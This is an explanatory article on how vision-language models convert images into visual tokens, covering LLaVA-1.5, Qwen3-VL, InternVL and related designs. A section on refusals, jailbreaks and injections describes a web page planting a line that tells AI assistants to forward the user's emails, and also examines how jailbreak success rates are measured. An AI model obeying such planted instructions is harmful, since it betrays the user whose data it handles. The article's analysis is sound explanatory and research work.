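# How language models take in images, and the safety risks this adds

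## How a language model reads, and what an image has to become

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. A user can upload a photograph, a chart or a scanned contract to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, ask about it, and get an answer in words. OpenAI introduced this ability to a mass audience in 2023 with GPT-4V, and the other large developers soon followed. The companies have not published the full designs of these products, but most of the open models that researchers can inspect put a component in front of an ordinary language model to convert images into a form it can process. That form depends on how the language model handles text.

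### Tokens and attention

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, and for each one the model stores a vector, a list of numbers set during training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The paper's English-to-German translation model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers. Large models today use vectors several times longer.

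A token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs, so "bank" begins with identical numbers in "river bank" and "bank loan". Attention is the operation that pulls the two apart. From each token's vector the model computes three more, called the query, the key and the value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens by taking dot products (multiply the two lists number by number, then add up), converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. For all tokens at once:

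$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. If "river" gets a large weight when the model updates "bank", the new vector for "bank" includes information from "river". The original transformer ran eight of these operations in parallel in each layer and stacked six layers. A model that writes text updates each token's vector using only that token and the tokens before it. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process.

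The formula does not depend on word order, so the model has to add information about position to the vectors. It also requires a lot of computation, because the model compares every token with every other. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a thousand tokens require a million comparisons and two thousand require four million. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. The instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents and the growing reply all have to fit inside it.

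This arithmetic works on any vector of the right length, whether or not it came from a word. Such a vector can occupy a place in the sequence, and later tokens can draw on it through attention. So an image has to become a sequence of vectors, each the same length as the model's text vectors, and few enough to fit in the context window. The vectors also have to carry information in a form that a network trained on text can use, which is harder to achieve.

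### Cutting a picture into patches

The obvious unit, the pixel, is too small. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, which would make about 2.5 billion comparisons in a single attention step. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, got round this by treating a small square of pixels, a patch, the way a language model treats a word. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into patches with sides of $P$ pixels, gives

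$$N = \frac{HW}{P^{2}}$$

patches. With 16-pixel patches the same image comes to 196, and the comparisons fall to about 38,000.

Each of those patches is a block of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels, three colour values each). The network flattens the block into a list and multiplies it by a matrix learned in training, which gives a vector of the length the transformer needs. It then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. At the start of training, these position vectors contain no information about the image's two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn it from examples. The patch vectors then pass through layers of attention, 12 in the smallest version and 32 in the largest, where each can take in information from all the others. The vector for a patch of plain brown fur can end up reflecting that the fur is part of a dog's ear, because the patches around it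 show the rest of the head.

This vision transformer needs a lot of training data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained it on 1.3 million images, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. Convolutional networks were the standard design at the time, and every layer in them is built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. When trained on 303 million images, the largest vision transformer scored 88.55% on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what a picture shows, which was about level with the best convolutional network. Smaller patches preserve more detail but require more computation, because halving the side of a patch quadruples the number of patches.

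### CLIP, or tying pictures to words

That first vision transformer learned to sort images into a fixed list of categories. CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, learned from captions instead, using 400 million image-caption pairs that OpenAI had collected from the internet. It consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. In each training step the two networks process a batch of $N$ pairs, and the training program computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$. It then adjusts both networks so that the $N$ true pairs score high and the $N^2-N$ false ones score low. For the images, the quantity to minimise is

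$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability CLIP assigns to the right caption among the $N$ in the batch, and $\tau$ is a learned number that sets how sharply CLIP separates the captions. A second term scores the choice of image for each caption, and training uses the average of the two. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, one training step involves more than a billion image-caption combinations.

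Radford and colleagues had first tried to make the network predict the caption word by word. It learned slowly because people write many different things next to a picture. Picking out the right caption is easier, but the image vector must still record what captions tend to mention, such as objects, actions, places and lettering. CLIP also gained some ability to read text in images and to guess where a photograph was taken, without being trained specifically for either.

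CLIP's image network became the usual vision encoder for language models because its vectors already group pictures by distinctions that language also makes. The language model uses different vectors, so a component called the connector converts CLIP's vectors into visual tokens, the vectors that enter the language model's input. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 and the first worked example, turns every image into 576 visual tokens.

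Training on captions may help less than CLIP's popularity suggests. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and a rival called DINO, which learns from images alone, on the same 10 million images with the same architecture. They then built each into LLaVA-1.5. The CLIP version did better mainly on questions that require reading text in a picture, getting 47.5% right compared with 40.0% for the DINO version. The two scored almost the same on general questions (46.2% and 46.0%) and on documents and charts (33.2% and 33.1%).

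Even that lead may depend on scale. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained both kinds of encoder on the same 2 billion images. CLIP mostly stopped improving beyond 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while DINO kept improving up to 7 billion. From 5 billion parameters upward, DINO could beat CLIP on average across 16 sets of visual questions. After 8 billion training examples, it had also caught up on text and charts. Captions therefore seem to be a shortcut that works well when data and computing power are limited.

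Some models now skip the encoder and pass patches to the language model through little more than one matrix. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, compared the two approaches in small models by measuring how much worse a model predicts text when a uniform grey image replaces the real one. They also shuffled the patches, which preserves colours and textures but destroys their arrangement. The encoder gave a large advantage with intact images, above all for reading, but almost none on five of six image types when the patches were shuffled. When a model had to read digits off a document, seeing the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with a pretrained encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points without one.

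Those models had at most about a billion parameters, and the gap is smaller in larger models. Ge and colleagues list Google's Gemma 4 12B among the production models without a separate encoder. On the same document images, Gemma and two other encoder-free families gained 0.53 to 0.76 nats (a unit of prediction error) from the arrangement of the patches, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with an encoder. Given enough training, a language model can evidently learn to see without a separate encoder, though a pretrained encoder already has much of that learning.

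### Refusals, jailbreaks and injections

A language model that has had only its first round of training continues text plausibly, and the plausible continuation of a request for a phishing website may well be a phishing website. Developers therefore add safety training. They show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, which are replies that decline the request. They also have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust its weights, or parameters, to make the better-rated kind of answer more likely. Safety training changes probabilities rather than giving the model a list of banned topics to consult, and the change is most dependable on inputs that resemble the training examples.

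A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The attacker is the user, who might rephrase the request, encode it, put it in a story or attach something to it.

In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page whose writer has planted a line telling AI assistants to forward the reader's latest emails to some address. The user's request and the page arrive as one sequence of tokens, and attention works the same way on both. Whether the model summarises the planted line or obeys it depends on what it has learned about where instructions legitimately come from. Training against harmful requests does not help much, because forwarding an email is an ordinary request and is harmful here only because it didn't come from the user.

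Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a small change to any part of the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker sees only the replies and must work by trial and error. Companies keep the weights of their leading products private, but an attack built with white-box access to an open model sometimes transfers, meaning that it also works on a closed one.

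### Attack success rates and why they do not compare

Studies of jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with under a given attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, makes a good case that rates from different studies mostly aren't comparable.

A high attack success rate is weak evidence of danger when the test requests are not clearly harmful. In one widely cited set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, models complied with 31% to 52% without being attacked. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the set included, for example, a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no sensible reading of a company's rules forbids. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two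 plainly acceptable.

The number of attempts can matter even more. A study that introduced a new jailbreak reported a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for an established method. But the new method had 392 tries at each request and counted its best reply, while the old one got a single reply. If a request succeeds with probability $p$ on one try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

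$$1-(1-p)^{K}$$

and with $p=0.01$ and $K=392$ that comes to 0.98. A model that gives way once in a hundred tries looks almost defenceless. Chouldechova and colleagues also took the 160 prompts, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the study the prompts came from, and sampled 50 replies to each with the randomness turned up. The success rate was 0.83 with no jailbreak involved. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 0.88 on its own count (with a somewhat different judge, so the two figures are only roughly comparable).

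That leaves the judge, the person or, more often, the program that decides whether a reply counts as compliance. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the rate a study will report on average is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In a worked example, Chouldechova and colleagues take two models that both truly give way half the time and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies of each. The study would still report 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. The arithmetic works out if the judge catches 76% of real successes and miscounts 16% of failures on the first model, with 90% and 30% on the second. Such lopsided errors do occur: two judges in an earlier study often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one,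 and rarely made that mistake with other models.

An attack success rate of 60% in one paper and 40% in another does not establish which attack is stronger or which model is safer. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable if it uses the same requests, number of attempts and judge with and without an image, though the judge may still err more often on one kind of attack than on another.

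When a model accepts images, a photograph can reveal things to it that the owner never put into words. Each image also takes up tokens, which adds to the cost of running the model. Anyone who can get an image in front of the model can add vectors to its input and so influence it, whether that person is the user or a stranger whose web page the user opens.

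## LLaVA-1.5: every image becomes 576 tokens

LLaVA-1.5 is an open vision-language model from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, assembled it from two existing networks: CLIP's image network, which serves as the vision encoder, and Vicuna, a chatbot built on Meta's Llama 2. The only new part is a small connector between them. Many later models adapted this design, and it is simple enough to follow a single photograph through it with basic arithmetic.

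### From photograph to visual tokens

Take a phone photograph 4000 pixels wide and 3000 high. CLIP's encoder accepts only squares of 336 by 336 pixels, so the software adds plain borders to make the photograph square and then shrinks it. (Hugging Face's *LLaVa* (2023), the documentation for a widely used copy of the model, notes that users have to switch the padding on to match the original.) The encoder cuts the shrunken square into patches with sides of 14 pixels:

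$$N=\left(\frac{336}{14}\right)^{2}=24\times 24=576$$

The patches pass through the encoder's attention layers, and LLaVA-1.5 takes the output of the second-to-last layer, which is a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. CLIP also computes one vector for the whole image, which LLaVA-1.5 discards.

The smaller version of Vicuna, with 7 billion parameters, uses text vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the encoder's vectors are too short for it. The connector lengthens them one at a time:

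$$h_i = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 z_i + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $z_i$ is the encoder's vector for patch $i$, $h_i$ is the finished visual token, and the matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and the lists $b_1$, $b_2$ are what the connector learns. GELU is a function that pushes negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Without it the two matrices would collapse into a single one, which is what the first LLaVA had. With a middle layer as wide as the output, the connector has about

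$$1{,}024\times 4{,}096 + 4{,}096\times 4{,}096 \approx 21\text{ million}$$

parameters, or 0.3% of the language model's. The larger Vicuna, with 13 billion parameters, needs longer vectors. *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes the conversion there as going from 576 × 1,024 numbers to 576 × 5,120, and the same sum gives a connector of about 31 million parameters.

The connector applies the same matrices to each patch separately, so 576 vectors go in and 576 come out. They enter the language model's input between the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's question. Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), processes them like any other tokens in every layer. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the question that follows doesn't affect the visual tokens in any layer. If the user asks about a number plate, the question's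 tokens have to get the plate's details from vectors that the model computed without using the question.

### Two stages of training

Before training, the connector's matrices hold random numbers, so Vicuna can't use its output. The training method comes from the original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) had described six months earlier.

In the first stage the encoder and the language model are both frozen, meaning that training leaves their weights alone, and only the connector learns. The model receives an image with a request to describe it briefly, and training raises the probability of the true caption, word by word:

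$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L \mid h, q)=\prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid h, q, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $h$ stands for the visual tokens, $q$ for the request and $x_1$ to $x_L$ for the tokens of the caption. Because Vicuna cannot change, the only way to make "suitcase" more probable is to adjust the connector until its output moves Vicuna in that direction. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 image-caption pairs for this stage, which took about six hours on eight A100 processors.

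The second stage unfreezes the language model, Vicuna, and trains it together with the connector on 665,000 examples of questions and answers. This takes about 20 hours, and the encoder stays frozen throughout. Liu and colleagues used a text-only version of GPT-4 to write about 158,000 of the examples. They gave it several human-written captions of each picture and the coordinates of the objects in it, and it wrote conversations as if it could see the picture. Another 40,000 examples are ordinary text conversations with no image.

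The second stage seems to matter more than the connector's design. Liu and colleagues added their improvements one at a time and measured each result on MME, a test of yes-or-no questions about pictures. The original LLaVA scored 809.6. Training on a standard set of short visual questions raised the score to 1,197.0, and adding an instruction to those questions to answer with a single word or phrase raised it to 1,323.8. Replacing the single matrix with the two-layer connector then added only 31 points. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, likewise credits most of the model's behaviour to the instruction data rather than its architecture. The order of the steps may have exaggerated the effect of the earlier ones, but the gap is large.

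### One token for 28,000 pixels

After padding, the photograph is 4000 pixels square and is divided into 24 patches per side. Each patch covers about 167 by 167 original pixels, or nearly 28,000 in total. The picture fills 24 columns and 18 rows of the grid, so 432 tokens represent the photograph and the other 144 represent blank border. Cropping the photograph to its middle square instead would reduce the number of original pixels per token to 15,625 but lose a quarter of the picture.

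Suppose the photograph shows a landscape A4 page that fills the width of the frame. In the original, the lower-case letters of 10-point type are more than 20 pixels tall and easy to read. After shrinking, they are about two pixels tall, and one token covers a 12-millimetre square of the page, nearly three lines of type. A headline in letters a centimetre high would still be legible at 11 pixels, but the body text, footnotes and numbers in a table would not. A street sign in the background of a holiday picture would also be illegible.

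The detail is lost before the encoder starts work. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels holds only 588 colour values, fewer than the 1,024 numbers in the encoder's vector for it, so the vector has plenty of room for what is left of the image. A better language model doesn't recover the letters either. In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) rebuilt LLaVA-1.5 around newer language models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, the version with 3 billion parameters scored 22.8 out of 100 and the version with 7 billion scored 27.0.

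LLaVA-1.5 may invent plausible details when it can't make out the real ones, and Liu and colleagues suspect that low resolution teaches it to. If the training answers keep mentioning details too small for the model to make out, it learns to produce such details whether or not it has evidence for them. They report that invented content in long descriptions fell markedly when they raised the resolution to 448 by 448 pixels. On POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not there, the higher-resolution version gained half a point at most, so raising the resolution probably reduces invented fine detail more than invented objects. Changing the prompt also helps. LLaVA-1.5 correctly identified 11.1% of the unanswerable questions that visually impaired people had asked about their own photographs, and 67.8% once the prompt told it to reply "Unanswerable" when the information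 was insufficient.

### Squeezing the image into fewer vectors

LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens per image were a lot compared with earlier models. Salesforce's *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) used 32, whatever the size of the image. Its connector, the Q-Former, is a transformer with 188 million parameters. Its input is 32 vectors, called queries, which are learned in training and are the same for every image. The queries exchange information with one another through attention, and in every other layer they also attend to the encoder's output, so each can gather information from anywhere in the image. A final matrix converts the 32 results to vectors of the length the language model needs, and these enter its input ahead of the text.

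The Q-Former has to be selective because its output is so small. With a CLIP encoder and images of 224 by 224 pixels, it takes in 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers and outputs 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth as many numbers. Li and colleagues intended it to keep what matters for language and filter out the rest. They first trained it on its own to match images with captions and to write captions, then attached it to a frozen language model.

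DeepMind's Flamingo leaves the text sequence almost untouched. Its resampler, which also works with learned queries, reduces an image or a whole video to 64 vectors. These vectors never take places in the language model's input, so they aren't visual tokens in the strict sense. Instead, *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) inserts new layers between the frozen layers of the language model. These layers use cross-attention, in which the text tokens supply the queries and the image supplies the keys and values. Each new layer's output is multiplied by $\tanh(\alpha)$ before it joins the rest, where $\alpha$ is a learned number that starts at zero. Flamingo therefore starts out behaving exactly like the text-only model, and the image gains influence only as training moves $\alpha$ away from zero. A text token attends directly only to the image just before it. The largest Flamingo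 could still use up to 32 images with captions in one prompt, although it was trained on no more than five at a time. This design gave it about 10 billion trainable parameters.

Researchers disagree about whether this machinery is worth having. Alayrac and colleagues found that their resampler beat a plain two-layer connector like LLaVA's. Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters outscored IDEFICS, an open model based on Flamingo's design with 80 billion, by 64.3 to 54.5 on the broad test MMBench. But the two models differ in too many ways for that comparison to settle much. A closer comparison is between LLaVA and InstructBLIP, a successor of BLIP-2, at the same 224-pixel resolution. LLaVA scored higher on three tests with a language model half the size and only part of InstructBLIP's training data. However, LLaVA's language model was trained on the visual questions,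 while only the Q-Former was trained in InstructBLIP. My guess, which these results fit but don't prove, is that a language model needs an elaborate connector only when it is frozen.

### Image codes, and no encoder at all

Chameleon, which Meta released in 2024, turns images into tokens that are much more like words. Its image tokenizer is a separate network that compresses each region of the image into a vector, then replaces it with the nearest entry in a fixed list called the codebook. According to *MoMa* (2024), a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes 1,024 codes from a codebook of 8,192, and those 8,192 codes belong to the same 65,536-entry vocabulary as the text tokens. *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) reports that each codebook vector contains 256 numbers.

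Chameleon represents a picture as a string of vocabulary items, so it can generate images as well as process them. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) explains that the model predicts 1,024 codes in a row, which a decoder turns into an image file. Pretrained language models don't have these codes in their vocabularies, so Meta trained Chameleon from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed text and images.

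The codes also compress the image heavily. Choosing one entry out of 8,192 takes 13 bits, so the whole picture takes 13,312 bits, or less than 1.7 kilobytes, compared with 786 kilobytes for the uncompressed pixels. Small lettering is among the details lost. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in *Compression Tells Intelligence* that models built to understand images mostly keep continuous vectors, which can take any value, while codebooks are central to models that generate images.

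Models without a separate encoder, such as Gemma 4 12B, also use continuous vectors. Leaving out the encoder saves its computation but doesn't by itself shorten the sequence. A 336-pixel square image cut into 14-pixel square patches would still become 576 tokens, unless the model merged some of them.

### What a fixed count gains and loses

Because the token count is fixed, a developer knows in advance how much memory and computation an image will need. The encoder always receives images at the size it was trained on, and the connector can stay simple. But seven images take up 4,032 tokens, which nearly fills Vicuna's context window of 4,096.

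The number of tokens also doesn't depend on what the picture contains. An icon of 100 by 100 pixels gets 576 tokens, about one for every 17 pixels, and so does a photographed contract. A panorama four times as wide as it is high gets only 144 tokens for the scene, because LLaVA-1.5 pads the image to a square and the other 432 tokens cover the padding.

LLaVA-1.5-HD, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, accepts larger images by cutting them into tiles of 224 by 224 pixels. It encodes each tile separately and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image so that the model can tell how the tiles fit together. Four tiles and the copy make 1,280 visual tokens, before the software discards those that cover only padding and marks the end of each row. The score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended visual conversation, rose from 36.1 to 39.4. The score on TextVQA, which asks about lettering in photographs,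 rose only from 61.3 to 62.5, but the four tiles together still cover just 448 by 448 pixels.

Hugging Face's *My Journey Into Vision Models* (2025) describes three later models. MiniCPM-V also slices large images. Gemma 3 accepts larger images, then pools neighbouring vectors to shorten the sequence. Qwen2-VL takes images of different sizes and records where each patch belongs. Variable token counts have since become common, while DeepSeek-OCR uses very few tokens for a page of text.

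LLaVA-1.5's basic design has lasted better than its figure of 576 tokens per image. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by Tencent, still calls the separate vision encoder the dominant approach, and lists Llama 4 (2025), Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 31B (both 2026) among the models that use one. The survey describes the field as moving from "late fusion", in which a shallow connector joins an encoder to a frozen language model, towards networks that combine images and text more deeply. These categories don't fit all the models exactly. LLaVA is the survey's example of late fusion, although its language model is frozen only in the first stage of training. "Early fusion" models are supposed to do without independent encoders, but the category includes Chameleon, whose image tokenizer is a separately trained network.

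### Should the language model treat visual tokens like words?

Kim and colleagues found that visual tokens come to resemble words only inside the language model. The first LLaVA paper had likened the connector's training to building a visual tokenizer for the frozen language model, which suggests that the tokens would already resemble words on entry. Kim and colleagues took a visual token as it entered the model and looked for the word vectors closest to it in direction. The nearest matches were mostly fragments of computer code unrelated to the picture, and the similarity was about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means none in common. At the other end of the model, the same positions yielded words that fitted the picture, such as "tail" and "belly" for patches of a cat, and "guitar" and "helmets" in another picture. The model learned to translate patches into words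 without being trained to label them, because predicting the answers required it.

So the language model does part of the visual processing. An image can also put vectors into the input that no typed text could produce, because text can only contribute vectors from the model's vocabulary.

Kim and colleagues tested how much this processing inside the language model matters by training a version in which visual tokens could not draw on other tokens, though text tokens could still draw on the visual ones. The average score on text and charts fell from 27.4 to 10.7 with a 3-billion-parameter language model, but only from 31.8 to 27.6 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so larger models may depend less on this processing.

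Their own design, LLaViT, keeps the 576 visual tokens but changes three things. First, visual tokens get their own matrices for computing queries, keys and values, which start as copies of the text matrices and are already trained during the caption stage. Second, visual tokens can attend to one another in both directions inside the language model, whereas in LLaVA-1.5 a patch at the top left can't receive information there from one at the bottom right. Third, the connector receives vectors from the encoder's 5th, 15th and 23rd layers, joined end to end into 3,072 numbers per patch.

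The modified model with 3 billion parameters averaged 47.6 on two tests of close visual attention, up from 39.3 without the changes and slightly above the 46.3 of an unmodified model with 14 billion. Nearly all of the gain came from one test, MMVP, where the score rose from 24.0 to 38.7, while the other score rose by two points. The separate matrices brought the largest single improvement at the 3-billion size, though part of it may come from their extra training on captions, a stage in which the ordinary model's attention weights are frozen.

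On scanned documents, LLaViT scored 28.7 with 3 billion parameters and 31.9 with 7 billion, which is better than LLaVA-1.5 but still poor. Changing how attention is arranged cannot recover letters that have been shrunk to two pixels. When Kim and colleagues also split the images into tiles, allowing up to 2,880 visual tokens, LLaViT's lead on text and charts grew from 3.9–5.7 points to 5.3–8.5 points across the three larger language models.

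## Qwen3-VL: the number of tokens follows the size of the image

LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to the same small square. Qwen3-VL, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025, keeps each image close to its original size and uses more tokens for larger images. Researchers call this native resolution. Alibaba's Qwen Team describes the design in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3.5, the 2026 successor, keeps most of it. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes a similar encoder and connector in Qwen3.5, and *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) mentions the same variable image sizes and two-dimensional positions.

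### From pixels to tokens

Before encoding, software resizes the image so that its height and width are multiples of 32 pixels. *Multimodal Data Processing*, the manual for VeOmni, a library for training models that take in images, describes this kind of resizing. The resizing preserves the image's proportions, fits the image to the patch grid and keeps the total number of pixels between a minimum and a maximum.

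The vision encoder is SigLIP-2, a relative of CLIP from Google, and its patches have sides of 16 pixels. The connector, which the Qwen Team calls a merger, then turns the vectors of each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring patches into a single visual token. One token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels, and an image of height $H$ and width $W$ becomes

$$T=\frac{H\times W}{32^{2}}$$

visual tokens. A small photograph of 640 by 480 pixels has 40 × 30 = 1,200 patches, which merge into 20 × 15 = 300 tokens. An A4 page scanned at 200 dots per inch is 1654 by 2339 pixels. The software resizes it to 1664 by 2336, and it becomes 52 × 73 = 3,796 tokens. Each of these covers a square of paper about 4 millimetres wide, enough for one line of 10-point type and two or three letters. In the LLaVA-1.5 example a token had to cover 12 millimetres.

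The previous model, Qwen2.5-VL, also merged patches in groups of four, but its patch size was 14 pixels, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). An image of 896 by 896 pixels takes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL, according to *VTCBench* (2025).

A settings file on Hugging Face limits Qwen3-VL's images to between 65,536 and 16,777,216 pixels in total, or 64 to 16,384 tokens. An icon of 100 by 100 pixels is below the minimum, so the software enlarges it to 256 by 256 pixels, or 64 tokens. The context window of 262,144 tokens fits 69 of the scanned pages and a short question.

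Merging happens after the encoder finishes, so the encoder must still process all 15,184 patches of the scanned page. If every patch attends to every other, each layer makes about 230 million comparisons. Qwen2.5-VL reduced this work with window attention, in which a patch exchanges information only with nearby patches.

Qwen3-VL also uses more of the encoder's intermediate results, through a method called DeepStack. It takes vectors from three levels of the encoder, passes them through extra mergers and adds them to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model. This gives the language model information from different stages of visual processing without lengthening the sequence. Qwen3.5 dropped DeepStack, according to *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing*.

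The Qwen Team first trained only the merger, much as in LLaVA-1.5, but used about 67 billion tokens for this stage. They then trained the whole model, including the encoder, on roughly 2.1 trillion more.

### Rows and columns

Visual tokens enter the language model row by row as a single sequence, so a token's place in the sequence does not by itself determine its position in the image. The token directly below another comes 20 places later in the 640-pixel photograph and 52 places later in the scanned page. A model that numbered tokens only by their place in the sequence would have to learn a different distance for "directly below" at every image width.

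Qwen3-VL avoids this with a two-dimensional version of rotary position embedding (RoPE). Ordinary RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, the attention score between a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ depends on

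$$(R_m q)^{T}(R_n k)=q^{T}R_{n-m}k$$

so only the distance $n-m$ matters. In the two-dimensional version, the row number sets the rotation for some pairs and the column number for the others. The score then depends on how many rows and columns separate two patches, wherever they lie in the image. Qwen3-VL's encoder also keeps the learned position vectors that SigLIP-2 came with, and stretches their grid to fit each image.

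The position scheme must also cover text and video, so each token gets three position numbers, for time, height and width. *Qwen-3D* (2026) explains that a word's three numbers are equal, which gives the same result as ordinary RoPE. The tokens of a still image share one time number and differ in height or width. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), on a later model that also accepts sound, adds that whatever follows an image starts at one more than the highest number used. If ten words with positions 0 to 9 come before the small photograph, its rows run from 10 to 24 and its columns from 10 to 29, so its 300 tokens use only 20 position numbers and the question after it begins at 30.

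The pairs rotate at different speeds. Fast rotations distinguish positions that are close together, and slow ones distinguish positions that are far apart. Qwen2-VL gave time, height and width one block of pairs each, so each dimension had an uneven mix of speeds. Qwen3-VL assigns the pairs to the three dimensions in turn, so that each gets both fast and slow ones. The Qwen Team made this change mainly for long videos.

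### Tiling in InternVL

InternVL, a family of open models from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cuts large images into tiles, as LLaVA-1.5-HD did. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang et al., 2026) describes the procedure in recent versions. The software picks the grid of up to 12 tiles whose shape is closest to the image's, resizes the image to fill the grid, and cuts it into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels. The encoder processes each tile as a separate image of 1,024 patches, which InternVL then merges into 256 visual tokens. If there is more than one tile, the model also receives a thumbnail of the whole image, the size of one tile. The maximum, for 12 tiles and a thumbnail, is 13 × 256 = 3,328 tokens.

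The grid depends mostly on the image's shape, and size only breaks ties. A 640 by 480 photograph has the proportions 4:3, so the software enlarges it to fill a grid of 4 × 3 tiles and it takes up the maximum number of tokens, 11 times as many as in Qwen3-VL. Working through the rules for four images gives these counts:

| Image | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon, 100 × 100 | 576 | 64 | 256 |
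| Small photograph, 640 × 480 | 576 | 300 | 3,328 |
| Scanned A4 page, 1654 × 2339 | 576 | 3,796 | 1,792 |
| Phone photograph, 4000 × 3000 | 576 | 11,750 | 3,328 |

Zhao and colleagues measured the same contrast on real test images. When they raised the longer side from 224 to 2,048 pixels, Qwen's token count grew by a factor of 34 to 88, depending on the model series and test. InternVL's token count grew by a median factor of 1.22, and the number of tiles did not change for 70.2% of the questions.

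Tiling greatly reduces the encoder's computation. Twelve tiles contain 12,288 patches. If the encoder processed them all as one image, it would make about 151 million comparisons per layer. Processing each tile separately reduces that to about 12.6 million.

The drawback of tiling is that a border can cut through an object. Suppose a photograph includes a shop's opening hours, and a tile border runs down the middle of an 8. The right half looks much like a 3, and the encoder can't use the left half because it processes each tile separately, so its vectors for that spot may well describe a 3. The language model then receives the two halves 241 places apart, because each tile's 16 rows of 16 tokens all come before the next tile's. The thumbnail shows the whole 8, but a digit 24 pixels tall and 16 wide in the tiles is only 8 tall and 4 wide there. A bus cut by the same border is less of a problem,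 since it is still easy to recognise in the thumbnail. In Qwen3-VL, the edge of a patch can also run through the 8, but the patches on either side can exchange information inside the encoder.

### Whole images against slices

Qwen and InternVL differ in their training data and language models as well as in tiling, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of tiling. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-UHD v3*, therefore trained two versions of one model, one that encodes the image whole and one that slices it into tiles. Both used SigLIP-2 as the encoder, Qwen2-7B as the language model, the same training data and a maximum image size of 1008 by 1008 pixels. On general tests, the whole-image version averaged 69.6% and the sliced version 67.5%.

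The gap was much wider on ShapeGrid, a set of artificial images of geometric shapes that Sun and colleagues made to test spatial perception. The whole-image version scored 73.6% and the sliced version 62.6%. They had lined the shapes up with the slices so that cut objects would not affect the result, so slicing evidently also makes it harder to relate whole objects in different slices.

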